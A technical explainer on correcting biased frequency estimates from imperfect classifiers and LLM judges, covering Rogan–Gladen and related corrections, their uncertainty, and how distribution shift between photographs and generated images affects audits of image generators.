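Quantification researchers use the name "probabilistic adjusted count" for a correction based on a classifier's average scores. Suppose the scores average 0.85 on women and 0.10 on men in the calibration set, and 0.25 on the surgeons a model generates. The corrected share of women is (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10), or 20%, whereas the uncorrected estimate is 25%. If every score is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the Rogan–Gladen correction. With several classes, average scores replace the percentages in the confusion matrix.

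Correcting with average scores instead of flags requires a similar assumption, that each class has the same average score in the calibration set as in the outputs. This can fail even when the flags' error rates are the same in both. If women all score 0.95 in the calibration set but 0.80 in a generator's outputs, a threshold of 0.5 still flags all of them, but their average score is lower.

### How uncertain a corrected frequency is

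A corrected frequency inherits uncertainty from the sample of outputs and from the calibration set. The usual way to combine the two is the delta method. It works out how far the estimate moves when each input changes slightly, and adds up the resulting variances. For n outputs, m₁ calibration items with the attribute and m₀ without it, the variance is the sum of

- output sample: q(1 − q) / (n × J²)
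- estimated specificity: (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / (m₀ × J²)
- estimated sensitivity: p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (m₁ × J²)

If the error rates were known exactly, only the output term would remain. The formula assumes that the calibration items are independent of the outputs being counted.

Suppose the evaluator of the surgeon images generated 1,000 of them and measured the classifier's error rates on 100 women and 100 men.

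| Source of uncertainty | Variance, in squared percentage points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 outputs | 2.4 | 34% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 women | 0.5 | 7% |
| Specificity, from 100 men | 4.2 | 59% |
| Total | 7.1 | 100% |

The standard error is the square root of 7.1, or 2.7 points, so the 95% interval extends about 5.2 points either way. Generating 10,000 images instead of 1,000 would reduce that margin only to 4.4 points, and no number of images could bring it below about 4.3. Because 80% of the surgeons are men, an error of one point in the specificity moves the estimate by 0.94 points, compared with only 0.24 for the same error in the sensitivity.

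A corrected frequency can depend heavily on a few people in the validation study. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* corrects an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. The corrected frequency is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About 80% of the variance comes from estimating the false-positive rate on only 32 people. The estimate would have been 5.7% if the test had flagged none of them and −1.0% if it had flagged two.

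A small J increases both kinds of uncertainty because the correction divides everything by it. An error of one point in the apparent frequency becomes 1.2 points in the corrected frequency when J is 0.85, and 3.3 points when J is 0.3. Errors in the false-positive rate grow in the same proportion. With a sensitivity of 70%, a specificity of 60% and a true frequency of 20%, the interval from 1,000 outputs would extend about 10 points either way even if the error rates were known exactly. If they were estimated from 100 calibration images of each class, it would extend 28 points.

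Correction can therefore make an estimate worse. The raw count of surgeons is biased by 2 points and has a standard error of 1.3, so its typical error is about 2.4 points. The corrected count has no appreciable bias but is typically off by 2.7. At a true frequency of 1%, however, the raw count's typical error is 4.9 points, while the corrected count's is still about 2.7. An evaluator doesn't know the true frequency in advance and so can't be sure which case applies, but the corrected estimate at least has an interval that reflects its error.

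The difference between two models is easier to estimate than either model's rate if the classifier has the same error rates on both. The false-positive rate subtracted from each model's count then cancels, and the corrected difference is (q_A − q_B) / J. For the two erasure methods that leave a concept in 1% and 3% of images, an error of one percentage point in the assumed specificity moves each estimate by more than a point but their difference by only about 0.02 points. The overlap between separate intervals for the two methods would therefore greatly overstate the uncertainty about their difference.

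### Intervals from small calibration sets

The delta method underestimates uncertainty when the calibration set contains no mistakes of one kind. If a classifier recognises all 20 women in the set, its estimated sensitivity is 100% and the estimated variance of that figure is zero, even though the classifier might still miss women in other images.

Lee and colleagues avoid this with an interval that Lang and Reiczigel developed in 2014 for disease surveys. They first add one imaginary correct decision and one imaginary mistake to each class of the calibration set, and about two flagged and two unflagged items to the outputs. They then apply the variance formula to the adjusted numbers and shift the centre of the interval slightly to allow for the skew that estimated error rates introduce. For the surgeons, with 100 calibration images of each class, the interval runs from 13.7% to 24.8%. The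 ordinary interval around the raw count, from about 19% to 25%, is roughly half as wide because it ignores the classifier's errors.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items. The 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time at every true frequency they tried. The ordinary interval around the raw count almost never contained it, except near the frequency at which the judge's errors cancel. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two language models answered better, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random tenth of the human votes as the calibration set. The intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but they extended 9 to 13 percentage points either way. Because the calibration items came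 at random from the same data, the judge's error rates on them were bound to match its error rates on the rest.

Crayton used a Bayesian calculation to handle small samples. It gives each error rate a probability distribution, using a prior that adds half a success and half a failure, and draws 200,000 combinations of values from these distributions. He corrected each prompt's rate of unsupported claims using the classifier's error rates for that prompt. This reduced the estimated effect of a confident prompt, compared with a neutral one, to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The correction removed much of the apparent effect, but the interval is too wide to show whether a smaller effect exists.

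### Which items to label

For a fixed number of calibration labels, the best division between the classes depends on which error rate contributes more uncertainty. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for classifiers with low error rates:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/q − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)].

The evaluator labels a pilot set of perhaps ten items of each class, estimates the two error rates, and uses the rule to divide the remaining labels. For the surgeon classifier, the ratio is about 2.5, so 200 labels should cover roughly 143 men and 57 women. The interval is then ±4.9 points, compared with ±5.2 for an equal split.

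To use the rule, the evaluator needs items whose class they know or can guess before labelling them. If they don't have such items, they can label a random sample of the outputs instead. In the surgeon example, 200 random images would contain about 160 men and 40 women, and the interval would be almost the same as under the rule.

An evaluator with labels for a random sample of the outputs could also ignore the classifier and report the share of the sample that has the attribute. With 200 labels, that estimate of the share of women among surgeons would have a margin of 5.5 points. Using the labels to correct the classifier's count on 1,000 further images reduces the margin to 4.9 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, analyse a maximum likelihood estimator that fits the true frequency and both error rates to all the data at once.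 According to their variance formula, it is as precise as the best weighted average of the label-only estimate and the corrected count, with a margin of 3.7 points here. They also prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in large samples of this kind.

Lee and colleagues work out when correction gives a better estimate than human labels alone, assuming that the classifier can process unlimited outputs. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for there to be any true frequency at which correction is better. If both are 90%, correction is better when the true frequency is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

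This condition is hard to meet in concept erasure. Suppose the true frequency is 1% and the evaluator wants to estimate it to within half a percentage point. Direct inspection would take about 1,500 labels. Calibrating a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would take about 10,200, because the evaluator must measure its false-positive rate precisely. At the same sensitivity, correction would need fewer labels than direct inspection only if the detector's specificity exceeded about 99.3%.

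### Estimates below zero or above one

The corrected frequency is negative whenever the apparent frequency is below the false-positive rate, and above 100% whenever the apparent frequency is above the sensitivity. If the detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 3% of a model's images, the estimate is (0.03 − 0.05) / 0.85, or −2.4%.

A negative estimate can come from chance. When a concept is absent, the apparent frequency equals the false-positive rate on average, so about half of corrected estimates will be negative even if every assumption holds. It can also mean that the error rates are wrong for these outputs. Ausvet warns in its online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, that estimates outside the possible range are inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. Sample sizes help distinguish these explanations.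 If the 3% came from 10,000 images and the 95% specificity from 5,000 clean ones, the gap between the 3% and the expected 5% false-positive rate would be more than five standard errors, and the evaluator should conclude that the detector behaves differently on the generated images.

Forman clipped impossible counts to the nearest possible value, either zero or the total. A quantification library from ISTI-CNR, an Italian research institute, also clips its estimates. Clipping never moves a single estimate further from the truth, but it biases the average upwards when the true frequency is near zero, because it raises negative estimates to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If an erasure method worked perfectly and the classifier's specificity was measured on 100 clean images, the clipped estimates from tests of 1,000 outputs would average about 1.1%. A reader who averaged them over many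 tests would conclude that traces of the concept remained. An auditor who corrects the counts for 20 prompts separately should therefore average the results before clipping. Readers could also mistake a clipped zero for proof of complete removal, so the auditor should report the unclipped estimate and the upper limit of its interval beside it.

Correcting a count can easily produce a negative rate, as happened in an audit of language models that recommend products. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four models for recommendations and measured how many of the titles were missing from the catalogue. One of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also judged whether each title matched a catalogue entry, and a person checked 201 of its decisions. For a catalogue of 62,423 films, the judge classified between 0.6% and 2.7% of recommended titles as missing.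 Correcting for the judge's errors made the rate negative for three of the four models.

The published figures suggest that the negative estimates come from the judge's false positives, not, as Ravikumar argues, from having only three missing titles among the hand-checked films. They imply that the judge wrongly reported one of the 40 titles that were present as missing, a false-positive rate of 2.5%. Apparent frequencies of 0.6%, 1.2% and 2.0% are below that rate, so the correction turns them into −1.9%, −1.3% and −0.5%, while 2.7% becomes 0.2%. Three titles give very little information about how well the judge recognises missing ones, but that ability affects only the correction's denominator, so more examples could not have made the negative estimates positive. A single mistake in 40 is compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 13%, and without that mistake the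 correction would have left the apparent frequencies unchanged.

The correction was more useful for a catalogue of toys, where the person had checked 78 titles and found 41 missing. The models' raw rates ranged from 49.3% to 61.0%, and their corrected rates ranged from 44.4% to 65.4%. The gap between the best and worst model grew from 12 to 21 points because the judge's J on toys was only about 0.56. Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main results for all the catalogues.

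### Carrying the uncertainty through by resampling

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) includes the correction in its main analysis. The paper compares human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals to estimate how often two reviewers raise the same criticism. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of criticisms as matching or non-matching. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching ones, for a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%.

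The variance formula above treats every output as independent, but pairs from the same paper are related. Kim and colleagues therefore used a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on resampled data. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew 82 papers at random with replacement, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity to reflect the size of the calibration set, and corrected the resulting frequency. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. An image auditor could do the same by resampling prompts along with all their images. If the classifier has no observed mistakes, this version of the bootstrap still treats it as perfect and needs an adjustment like Crayton's.

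| Pair of reviewers | Apparent frequency of matches | Corrected frequency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0% to 7.7% |
| A human and an AI model | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

The correction hardly changes the figure for two AI models because the judge's errors cancel out when the true frequency is about 20%. It reduces the figure for two humans by almost half, and the lower end of that interval is exactly zero because Kim and colleagues set negative values to zero.

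They conclude that AI reviewers overlap with each other about six times as much as human reviewers do. The ratio in the raw figures is about 3.5, and the increase to six depends on the three non-matching pairs that the judge got wrong. The corrected ratio would have been about 4 if the judge had got one wrong, and about 23 if it had got five wrong. The evidence that AI reviewers overlap more is strong, but the size of the ratio is very uncertain.

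The calibration pairs also differed from the pairs being counted. None of them compared two human reviewers. Kim and colleagues say the judge's error rates plausibly carry over to such pairs, but this is untested. Of the non-matching calibration pairs, 29% concerned the same part of a paper, compared with about 16% of the human–AI pairs that the judge considered non-matching. Two different criticisms of the same figure are probably easier to mistake for a match than criticisms of different figures. If so, the judge's specificity is higher on the full set than on the calibration set, and the corrected frequencies for human–AI pairs are too low.

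## How generated outputs differ from the data used to measure the classifier

Evaluators often measure a classifier's error rates on photographs, because large labelled collections already exist. Using those rates to correct a count of generated images assumes that some of the classifier's behaviour is the same on both kinds of image. Which behaviour must be the same depends on the correction method.

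### Three kinds of shift

Here, x is an image and y is its true class, for example whether the person looks like a woman. Two sets of images can differ in several ways, and researchers define each way by what stays the same in both sets.

In label shift, the class shares P(y) change, but the distribution of outputs within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, an updated model might depict women in 40% of its surgeon pictures instead of 20%, while the women and men it depicts look just as they did before.

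In covariate shift, the mix of images, P(x), changes, but the chance that a given image has each label, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, the updated model might show more surgeons at a distance and in masks, but raters would judge each such picture as they always have.

In concept drift, the relation between image and label changes, so the same image can get a different label even if the mix of images stays the same. This would happen if an evaluator decided that painted nudes no longer count as nudity.

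*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) connects label shift and covariate shift with how the data arise. Label shift is the natural assumption when the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift is the natural assumption when the features cause the label, as the words of a comment lead readers to call it toxic. Generated images can fit either description. The prompt "a photo of a female surgeon" specifies the class before the image is generated, which fits label shift. With "a photo of a surgeon", raters assign the class after seeing the image, which is closer to the toxic comment example. Most fairness audits use neutral prompts like this one.

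### What each correction needs

The Rogan–Gladen correction is exact under label shift, which leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged. The correction needs only these two rates to stay the same, so the images within each class can differ in other ways. For example, a generator could change every background without affecting the correction, as long as backgrounds don't affect the classifier's flags.

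The evaluator can instead average calibrated probabilities. They label a sample and find the share of items at each classifier score that have the attribute, which gives the calibration curve. They then replace each output's score with the corresponding share and average the results. This works if images with a given score are equally likely to have the attribute in the labeled sample and in the generated outputs.

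The two methods can give very different answers from the same count. Among the 1,000 surgeons, 82% of the flagged images and 2.6% of the unflagged ones showed women. If the classifier flags 56% of a new model's images, Rogan–Gladen gives 60%, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.56 × 0.82 + 0.44 × 0.026, or about 47%. The first answer is right if the classifier's error rates are the same for the new model, and the second is right if the shares of women among flagged and unflagged images are the same. We can't tell from the count alone which assumption holds. Wu and Resnick point out that assuming a fixed calibration curve dampens any change in the scores and limits the possible estimates, here to between 2.6% and 82%. Assuming that the classifier behaves the same way within each class amplifies changes and can push an estimate to 0% or 100%.

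Covariate shift alone can change the calibration curve, because images with the same score can differ in ways that affect the label. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.6 to both short-haired faces with make-up and long-haired faces with stubble. Raters call 90% of the first group women and 10% of the second. If the calibration set has equal numbers of each, raters call half the images with that score women. If a generator produces four faces with make-up for every one with stubble, the share rises to 74%, even though raters judge each type of face as before. The curve would stay fixed if the score captured everything in the image that affects the label.

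Moving from photographs to generated images can break both assumptions. Suppose an evaluator calibrates the surgeon classifier on portraits, half of them of women, and finds its usual 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A generator then produces 20% women and gives nearly everyone smooth skin, so the classifier correctly labels 95% of the women but only 90% of the men. It flags 27% of the images as women. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 26%. Averaging the calibrated probabilities gives 33%, which is further from the true 20% than the raw count.

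The labels can change too, since a collection of portraits may record each person's own gender instead of how they look.

### The error left after correction

The cost of using the wrong error rates has a simple formula. Let s and c be the classifier's actual sensitivity and specificity on the generated outputs. Let s′ and c′ be the rates the evaluator assumes, with J′ = s′ + c′ − 1. The actual rates determine the apparent frequency, from which the evaluator subtracts the assumed false-positive rate before dividing by J′:

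estimate = [s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p) − (1 − c′)] / J′.

Subtracting the true frequency p and collecting terms gives

error = [p × (s − s′) + (1 − p) × (c′ − c)] / J′.

Suppose an edited model still produces an erased concept in 1% of its images. The detector's sensitivity is 90% on photographs and on generated images alike. Its specificity is 97% on the photographs, where the evaluator measured it, but 93% on the generated images. The detector flags

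0.90 × 0.01 + 0.07 × 0.99 = 7.83%

of the outputs, and the corrected estimate is (0.0783 − 0.03) / 0.87, or about 5.6%. The correction has removed only a third of the raw count's error, and the estimate is still more than five times the true frequency. With 10,000 outputs, and the error rates treated as known, the 95% interval would run from about 4.9% to 6.2%. Testing the detector on more photographs would not help, because it would only measure the wrong specificity more precisely.

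The corrected estimate can also be wrong when the detector does better on generated images than on the data used to measure it. If its specificity on generated images were 99%, the raw count would be 1.9% and the corrected estimate −1.3%, so the correction would more than double the error.

The numerator of the error formula is an average of the two changes in the classifier's behaviour, weighted by p and 1 − p, so specificity matters most when the concept is rare, as it does with a raw count. If sensitivity in the example were ten points lower than assumed, the estimate would move by only about 0.1 points.

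When outputs are split nearly evenly, changes in sensitivity and specificity affect the estimate about equally, so their directions matter. Suppose a generator produces 50% women, and the classifier is assumed to have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If both rates are really four points lower, the two errors cancel and the corrected estimate is still 50%. If the classifier instead labels generated people as women more readily, so that sensitivity is four points higher and specificity four points lower, the estimate is 54.7%. Near an even split, a general loss of accuracy therefore distorts a fairness audit less than a shift towards one label does.

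Comparisons between models are more robust when the classifier has the same actual rates on both. The corrected difference is then the true difference multiplied by J / J′, where J uses the actual rates and J′ the measured ones. In the erasure example this ratio is 0.83 / 0.87, so the evaluator would understate the gap between two methods by only 5%.

### Tests of classifiers on both kinds of image

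*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared safety classifiers on real and generated images. The researchers used 158 keywords for 11 kinds of unsafe content to search LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, and Lexica, a gallery of pictures made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Two of them labelled each image as safe or unsafe, and a third joined when they disagreed. After dropping images that nobody could classify, they had 5,060 real and 5,086 generated images. Agreement between the labellers was moderate, with a kappa of 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

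They tested eight classifiers, seven of which covered sexual content. For that category, they report these F-measures:

| Classifier | Training images for this task | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW_Detector | Real | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Real | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | Not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | 0.692 | 0.815 |
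| GPT-4V | General-purpose model | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| InstructBLIP | General-purpose model | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| LLaVA | General-purpose model | 0.674 | 0.866 |

The two classifiers trained only on real images did worse on generated ones, while the one trained on generated images did better. LLaVA also did much better on them, so generated images are not harder for every classifier.

An F-measure also depends on how common the class is, and 69% of the real images in this category were unsafe, compared with 61% of the generated ones. This difference is too small to explain why Stable Diffusion's filter scored 0.833 on the real images but 0.727 on the generated ones. With the same error rates on both sets, the filter would have scored at least 0.777 on the generated images, apart from chance, so its error rates probably changed.

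Qu and colleagues don't report sensitivity and specificity separately for real and generated images, and an evaluator cannot recover them from the F-measure. The filter would score about 0.727 on the generated images if it recognised 57% of the sexual ones and raised no false alarms, or if it recognised 75% and wrongly flagged half the safe ones. If 1% of a model's outputs were sexual, the filter would flag 0.6% of all its outputs in the first case and 50% in the second.

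Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified images by content to find out what confused the classifiers. Two features stood out among the generated images, an artistic style and a grid layout of several small pictures. They then took real unsafe images that the classifiers had recognised, redrew them as oil paintings at six strengths, and separately tiled them into grids of three sizes. After they removed cases where the redrawing had changed the content, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. Recognition generally fell as the style became stronger or the grid larger. Some fall was likely because the classifiers had recognised every original, but that selection does not explain why stronger changes had larger effects.

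This change occurs within the unsafe class and lowers sensitivity, which breaks the assumption behind Rogan–Gladen. Concept drift may also contribute. Qu and colleagues call it an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe when it appears as art, and chose to label it by content regardless of style.

Later studies cover newer classifiers but have gaps of their own. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran four safety classifiers on 7.94 million generated images and 1.5 million photographs from the web:

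| Classifier | Share of photographs flagged | Share of generated images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 0.94% | 1.21% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.07% | 1.72% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | 1.18% | 2.43% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.38% | 12.76% |

At least one of the four classifiers flagged 6.1% of the photographs and about 16% of the generated images. Nobody labelled the images by hand, so some of the increase may be real. But if all four classifiers measured the same attribute, and each had the same error rates on both sets, each apparent increase would be the classifier's J times the true increase. Because J is at most 1, Llama Guard's rise of 9.4 points would require a true rise of at least 9.4 points. LlavaGuard's rise of 0.27 points would then imply a J below 0.03, barely better than chance. Either some error rates changed or the classifiers measure different things. The classifiers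 do follow different safety policies, so these figures are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) has human labels for 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's filter matched these labels on 59.0% of the images, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and a moderation service on 89.2%. The filter's figure is low partly because it is designed to detect sexual content, while the raters judged safety in general. Because the test has no matching set of photographs, it measures how accurate the classifiers are on generated images but not whether they are less accurate there than on photographs.

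For everyday objects, classifiers can lose almost no accuracy or most of it when applied to generated images instead of real ones. *GenSyn10* (2026) contains 60,000 small images from three generators, in the same ten classes as the standard photograph collection CIFAR-10. Classifiers trained on the photographs labelled up to 96.86% of the generated images correctly. In *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025), however, an older network called VGG16 had the right answer among its top three guesses for about 83% of real cats and dogs but 15% of synthetic ones. Poorly drawn animals may account for part of that drop.

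### Changes within a class of faces

Face classifiers show a similar range. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that FairFace is 97% accurate for gender and 90% accurate for race, and finds these figures consistent with a test on faces from the eight generators it audits. That test uses the demographic named in the prompt as the correct label.

*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) also used prompts with other attributes and found large differences in accuracy among women. On images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFace correctly labelled 68.7% of "happy" women but only 11.3% of "unhappy" ones. Another classifier, InsightFace, correctly labelled 84.8% and 28.5%. On images from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, InsightFace recognised only 1% of unhappy Black women as women.

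With differences this large, a modest change in the mix of expressions can make a correction badly wrong. DeepFace's sensitivity would be 40% on equal numbers of happy and unhappy women, but 63% on outputs where 90% of the women are happy. Even if the specificity were 99% in both cases, correcting those outputs with the 40% figure would give an estimate of 79% women when the true share is 50%.

These results are relevant to the audit by Gupta and Brown, who used DeepFace and acknowledge that it was trained mainly on photographs. They argue that a balanced set of images could appear 76.4% male only if the classifier's error were implausibly large. If DeepFace labelled all the men correctly, it would have to recognise only 47% of the women to produce that figure. Given the figures for unhappy women, an error that large is not implausible. But it would have produced about 13 disagreements in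 the 50 images they checked by eye, and they found two. This check on generated images is small, but it supports their conclusion better than the argument from plausibility does.

### Networks that tell real images from generated ones

Neural networks can learn to separate real from generated images almost perfectly. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained on equal numbers of photographs and outputs from diffusion models that had learned from the same photograph collection. Most networks were right more than 98% of the time on new images. In a control test, networks had to separate two batches from the same generator, and accuracy fell to about 50%.

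A network can distinguish generated images from real photographs even when both show the same subjects. In an experiment in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), a vision-language model described each of 10,400 photographs of bears and big cats, and four recent generators recreated it from the description. A network separated the originals from the copies with very high accuracy.

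People often do much worse, depending on the images. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people were right 54% of the time on a mixture of photographs and Midjourney pictures chosen to be difficult. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people averaged 85.2% accuracy on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3.

A classifier calibrated on photographs can have the same error rates on generated images, even if a network can tell the two kinds of image apart. If an invisible pattern were added to every image in a collection of portraits, a network could learn to separate the marked portraits from the originals every time. A gender classifier that ignored the pattern would still make the same mistakes on both.

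Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, use an inequality to limit how much a classifier's error rate can differ between real and generated images. The difference is at most D, the total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated images. D is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one set of images. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The same inequality applies to sensitivity and specificity if D compares only images within one true class.

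The best possible accuracy at separating equal numbers of real and generated images is (1 + D) / 2, so an accuracy of 98% means that D is at least 0.96. With D so close to 1, error rates could change by almost any amount, or not at all, without violating the inequality. A failed attempt at separation does not prove that D is small, since a better network might succeed.

The difference between a classifier's error on real images and its error on generated ones varies widely. Kua and Song trained 36 classifiers for each combination of four generators and six image collections, and recorded the largest gap among the 36. For blood cells, it was 1 percentage point with two of the generators. For CIFAR-10 photographs, it was 3 to 10 points with three diffusion-type generators and 77 points with a variational autoencoder, an older type that produces blurry pictures. Some of the 36 classifiers had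 trained partly on generated images, so these gaps are not estimates of how much the error of an auditor's classifier would change.

Whether the differences matter depends on where in the image they lie and which features the classifier uses. Yu and colleagues found that networks could recognise one model's outputs from any part of the image and from almost every level of detail except the coarsest. The differences might therefore affect a classifier that relies on skin texture but not one that relies on broad shapes.

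Generators also differ from one another. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a network identified with 100% accuracy which of four text-to-image models had made a picture, even when all the images were blurred. Measuring the classifier's error rates on another model's outputs instead of on photographs therefore doesn't guarantee the right rates, although being able to tell the models' images apart doesn't prove that the rates are wrong.

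### Choosing what to hold fixed

Wu and Resnick's framework makes the choice of assumption explicit by dividing the work into two phases. In the calibration phase, the evaluator runs the classifier on a base data set, labels a sample of it, and estimates the calibration curve. The curve and the distribution of scores together give the joint distribution of scores and true labels in the base set. In the extrapolation phase, the evaluator runs the classifier on a new target set without collecting more labels, and borrows one property from the base set, either the calibration curve or the distribution of scores within each true class.

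The evaluator can choose which items to label according to their scores, for example to get enough examples of a rare class. But the labelled sample then gives biased error rates. If someone labelled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged surgeons, about 84 would be women, 82 of them flagged. Sensitivity would seem to be 97% instead of 90%, and specificity 84% instead of 95%. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes, 220 and 780, restores the correct rates.

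Wu and Resnick simulated cases where the assumption was right and cases where it was wrong, using 20,000 items in each data set and up to 2,000 labels. When they assumed that the distribution of scores within each class stayed fixed, they looked for the class shares that best reproduced the scores in the target data set.

| What really stayed fixed | Classifier | True share in target | Estimate assuming fixed scores within classes | Estimate assuming a fixed calibration curve |
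|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within classes | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Scores within classes | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even a weak classifier gives an accurate answer under the right assumption, but under the wrong one a strong classifier is off by 3 to 7 points and a weak one by 36 to 65. In the last row, the scores rose sharply while the true share hardly changed from the base set's 31%. The method that assumed fixed scores within classes attributed the rise to more positives, so it estimated that nearly every item was positive. A generator update that made faces look more feminine to a weak classifier, but not to people, could have the same effect.

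The choice also mattered in real data. Wu and Resnick estimated the share of toxic comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube for each week of 2022. They used the toxicity classifier Perspective API, calibrated on about 1,150 labelled comments per platform from August 2021. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter/X appeared more toxic than Reddit if the calibration curve was assumed to have stayed the same, but less toxic if the distribution of scores within each class was. Sampling error was small compared with this disagreement.

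In May 2022 the classifier changed without any action by its users, and many comments began to receive much lower scores. Wu and Resnick rescored the old labelled comments and fitted a new calibration curve. Their estimates based on the curve stayed fairly steady, while those based on scores within classes dropped sharply. Since toxicity probably didn't fall on all three platforms that week, they took the steadier estimates as evidence for the calibration curve. Evaluators who use a hosted model to judge images can protect themselves in the same way, by keeping a labelled set and rescoring it regularly.

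Wu and Resnick say they offer limited guidance on which assumption suits a given case. As one check, they suggest repeating the analysis with a second, independent classifier and preferring the assumption under which the two classifiers give similar estimates. This check is weaker for generated images, because two classifiers trained on photographs may be misled by the same smooth skin or painted style.

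A more reliable check is to label a second sample from the target set and see which properties stayed the same. This need not take many labels if the aim is only to detect a problem. In the erasure example, if an evaluator believed the specificity was 97% but it had fallen to 93%, labelling about 190 clean outputs would give them an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Because 99% of the model's outputs are clean, a random sample of about that size would provide enough clean ones.

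## Quantifiers designed for shifted data

When evaluators can't label a new sample of outputs, they have to estimate the true frequency from unlabelled outputs and an existing calibration set. Machine learning researchers have designed several quantifiers for this. Most assume label shift, which means that the class shares can change but the distribution of the classifier's outputs within each class stays the same. A more recent approach, multicalibration, assumes covariate shift instead.

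### Black-box shift estimation

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, then in January it suddenly flags 5%. A hospital would want to know the real rate without diagnosing everyone again. The paper's method, black-box shift estimation (BBSE), uses only the program's outputs, so it works with any classifier.

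BBSE finds a weight for each class, which is the class's share in the new data divided by its share in the calibration set:

1. Run the classifier on the calibration set and record the share of items in each combination of true class and classifier label.
2. Run it on the new outputs and record the share with each label.
3. Find the class weights that make the calibration set reproduce the shares from step 2.
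4. Multiply each class's share in the calibration set by its weight.

Suppose the surgeon classifier, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, has a calibration set that is half women. Flagged women then make up 45% of the set, unflagged women 5%, flagged men 2.5% and unflagged men 47.5%. The classifier flags 22% of the generated surgeons, so the weights must satisfy

0.45 × w₁ + 0.025 × w₀ = 0.22

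0.05 × w₁ + 0.475 × w₀ = 0.78

The solution is w₁ = 0.4 for women and w₀ = 1.6 for men. The estimated share of women is 0.4 × 50%, or 20%, the same as the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

The two methods always agree when there are two classes and the classifier gives yes-or-no answers. Let a be the share of women in the calibration set. The first equation is then

sensitivity × (a × w₁) + (1 − specificity) × ((1 − a) × w₀) = q.

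BBSE's estimate of the true frequency p is a × w₁. Adding the two equations shows that a × w₁ and (1 − a) × w₀ sum to one, so the second bracket is 1 − p. BBSE therefore solves the same linear equation as the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that they learned of the earlier versions of the method only after submitting their paper. *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* (Moreo, González and del Coz, 2026) also treats BBSE and adjusted classify and count as one method.

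Lipton and colleagues mainly add theory and a way to retrain the classifier using the weights. They prove that the estimate converges to the truth under three conditions: label shift holds, every class in the new data also appears in the calibration set, and the confusion matrix has an inverse. An age classifier calibrated only on adults would break the second condition if the generator also drew children.

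They also derive an upper bound on the squared error of the weights. The bound grows with 1/σ², where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix from step 1. When the calibration set is split evenly between two classes and the classifier has equal sensitivity and specificity, σ is half of Youden's J. If J is halved, the evaluator therefore needs roughly four times as much data for the same guarantee.

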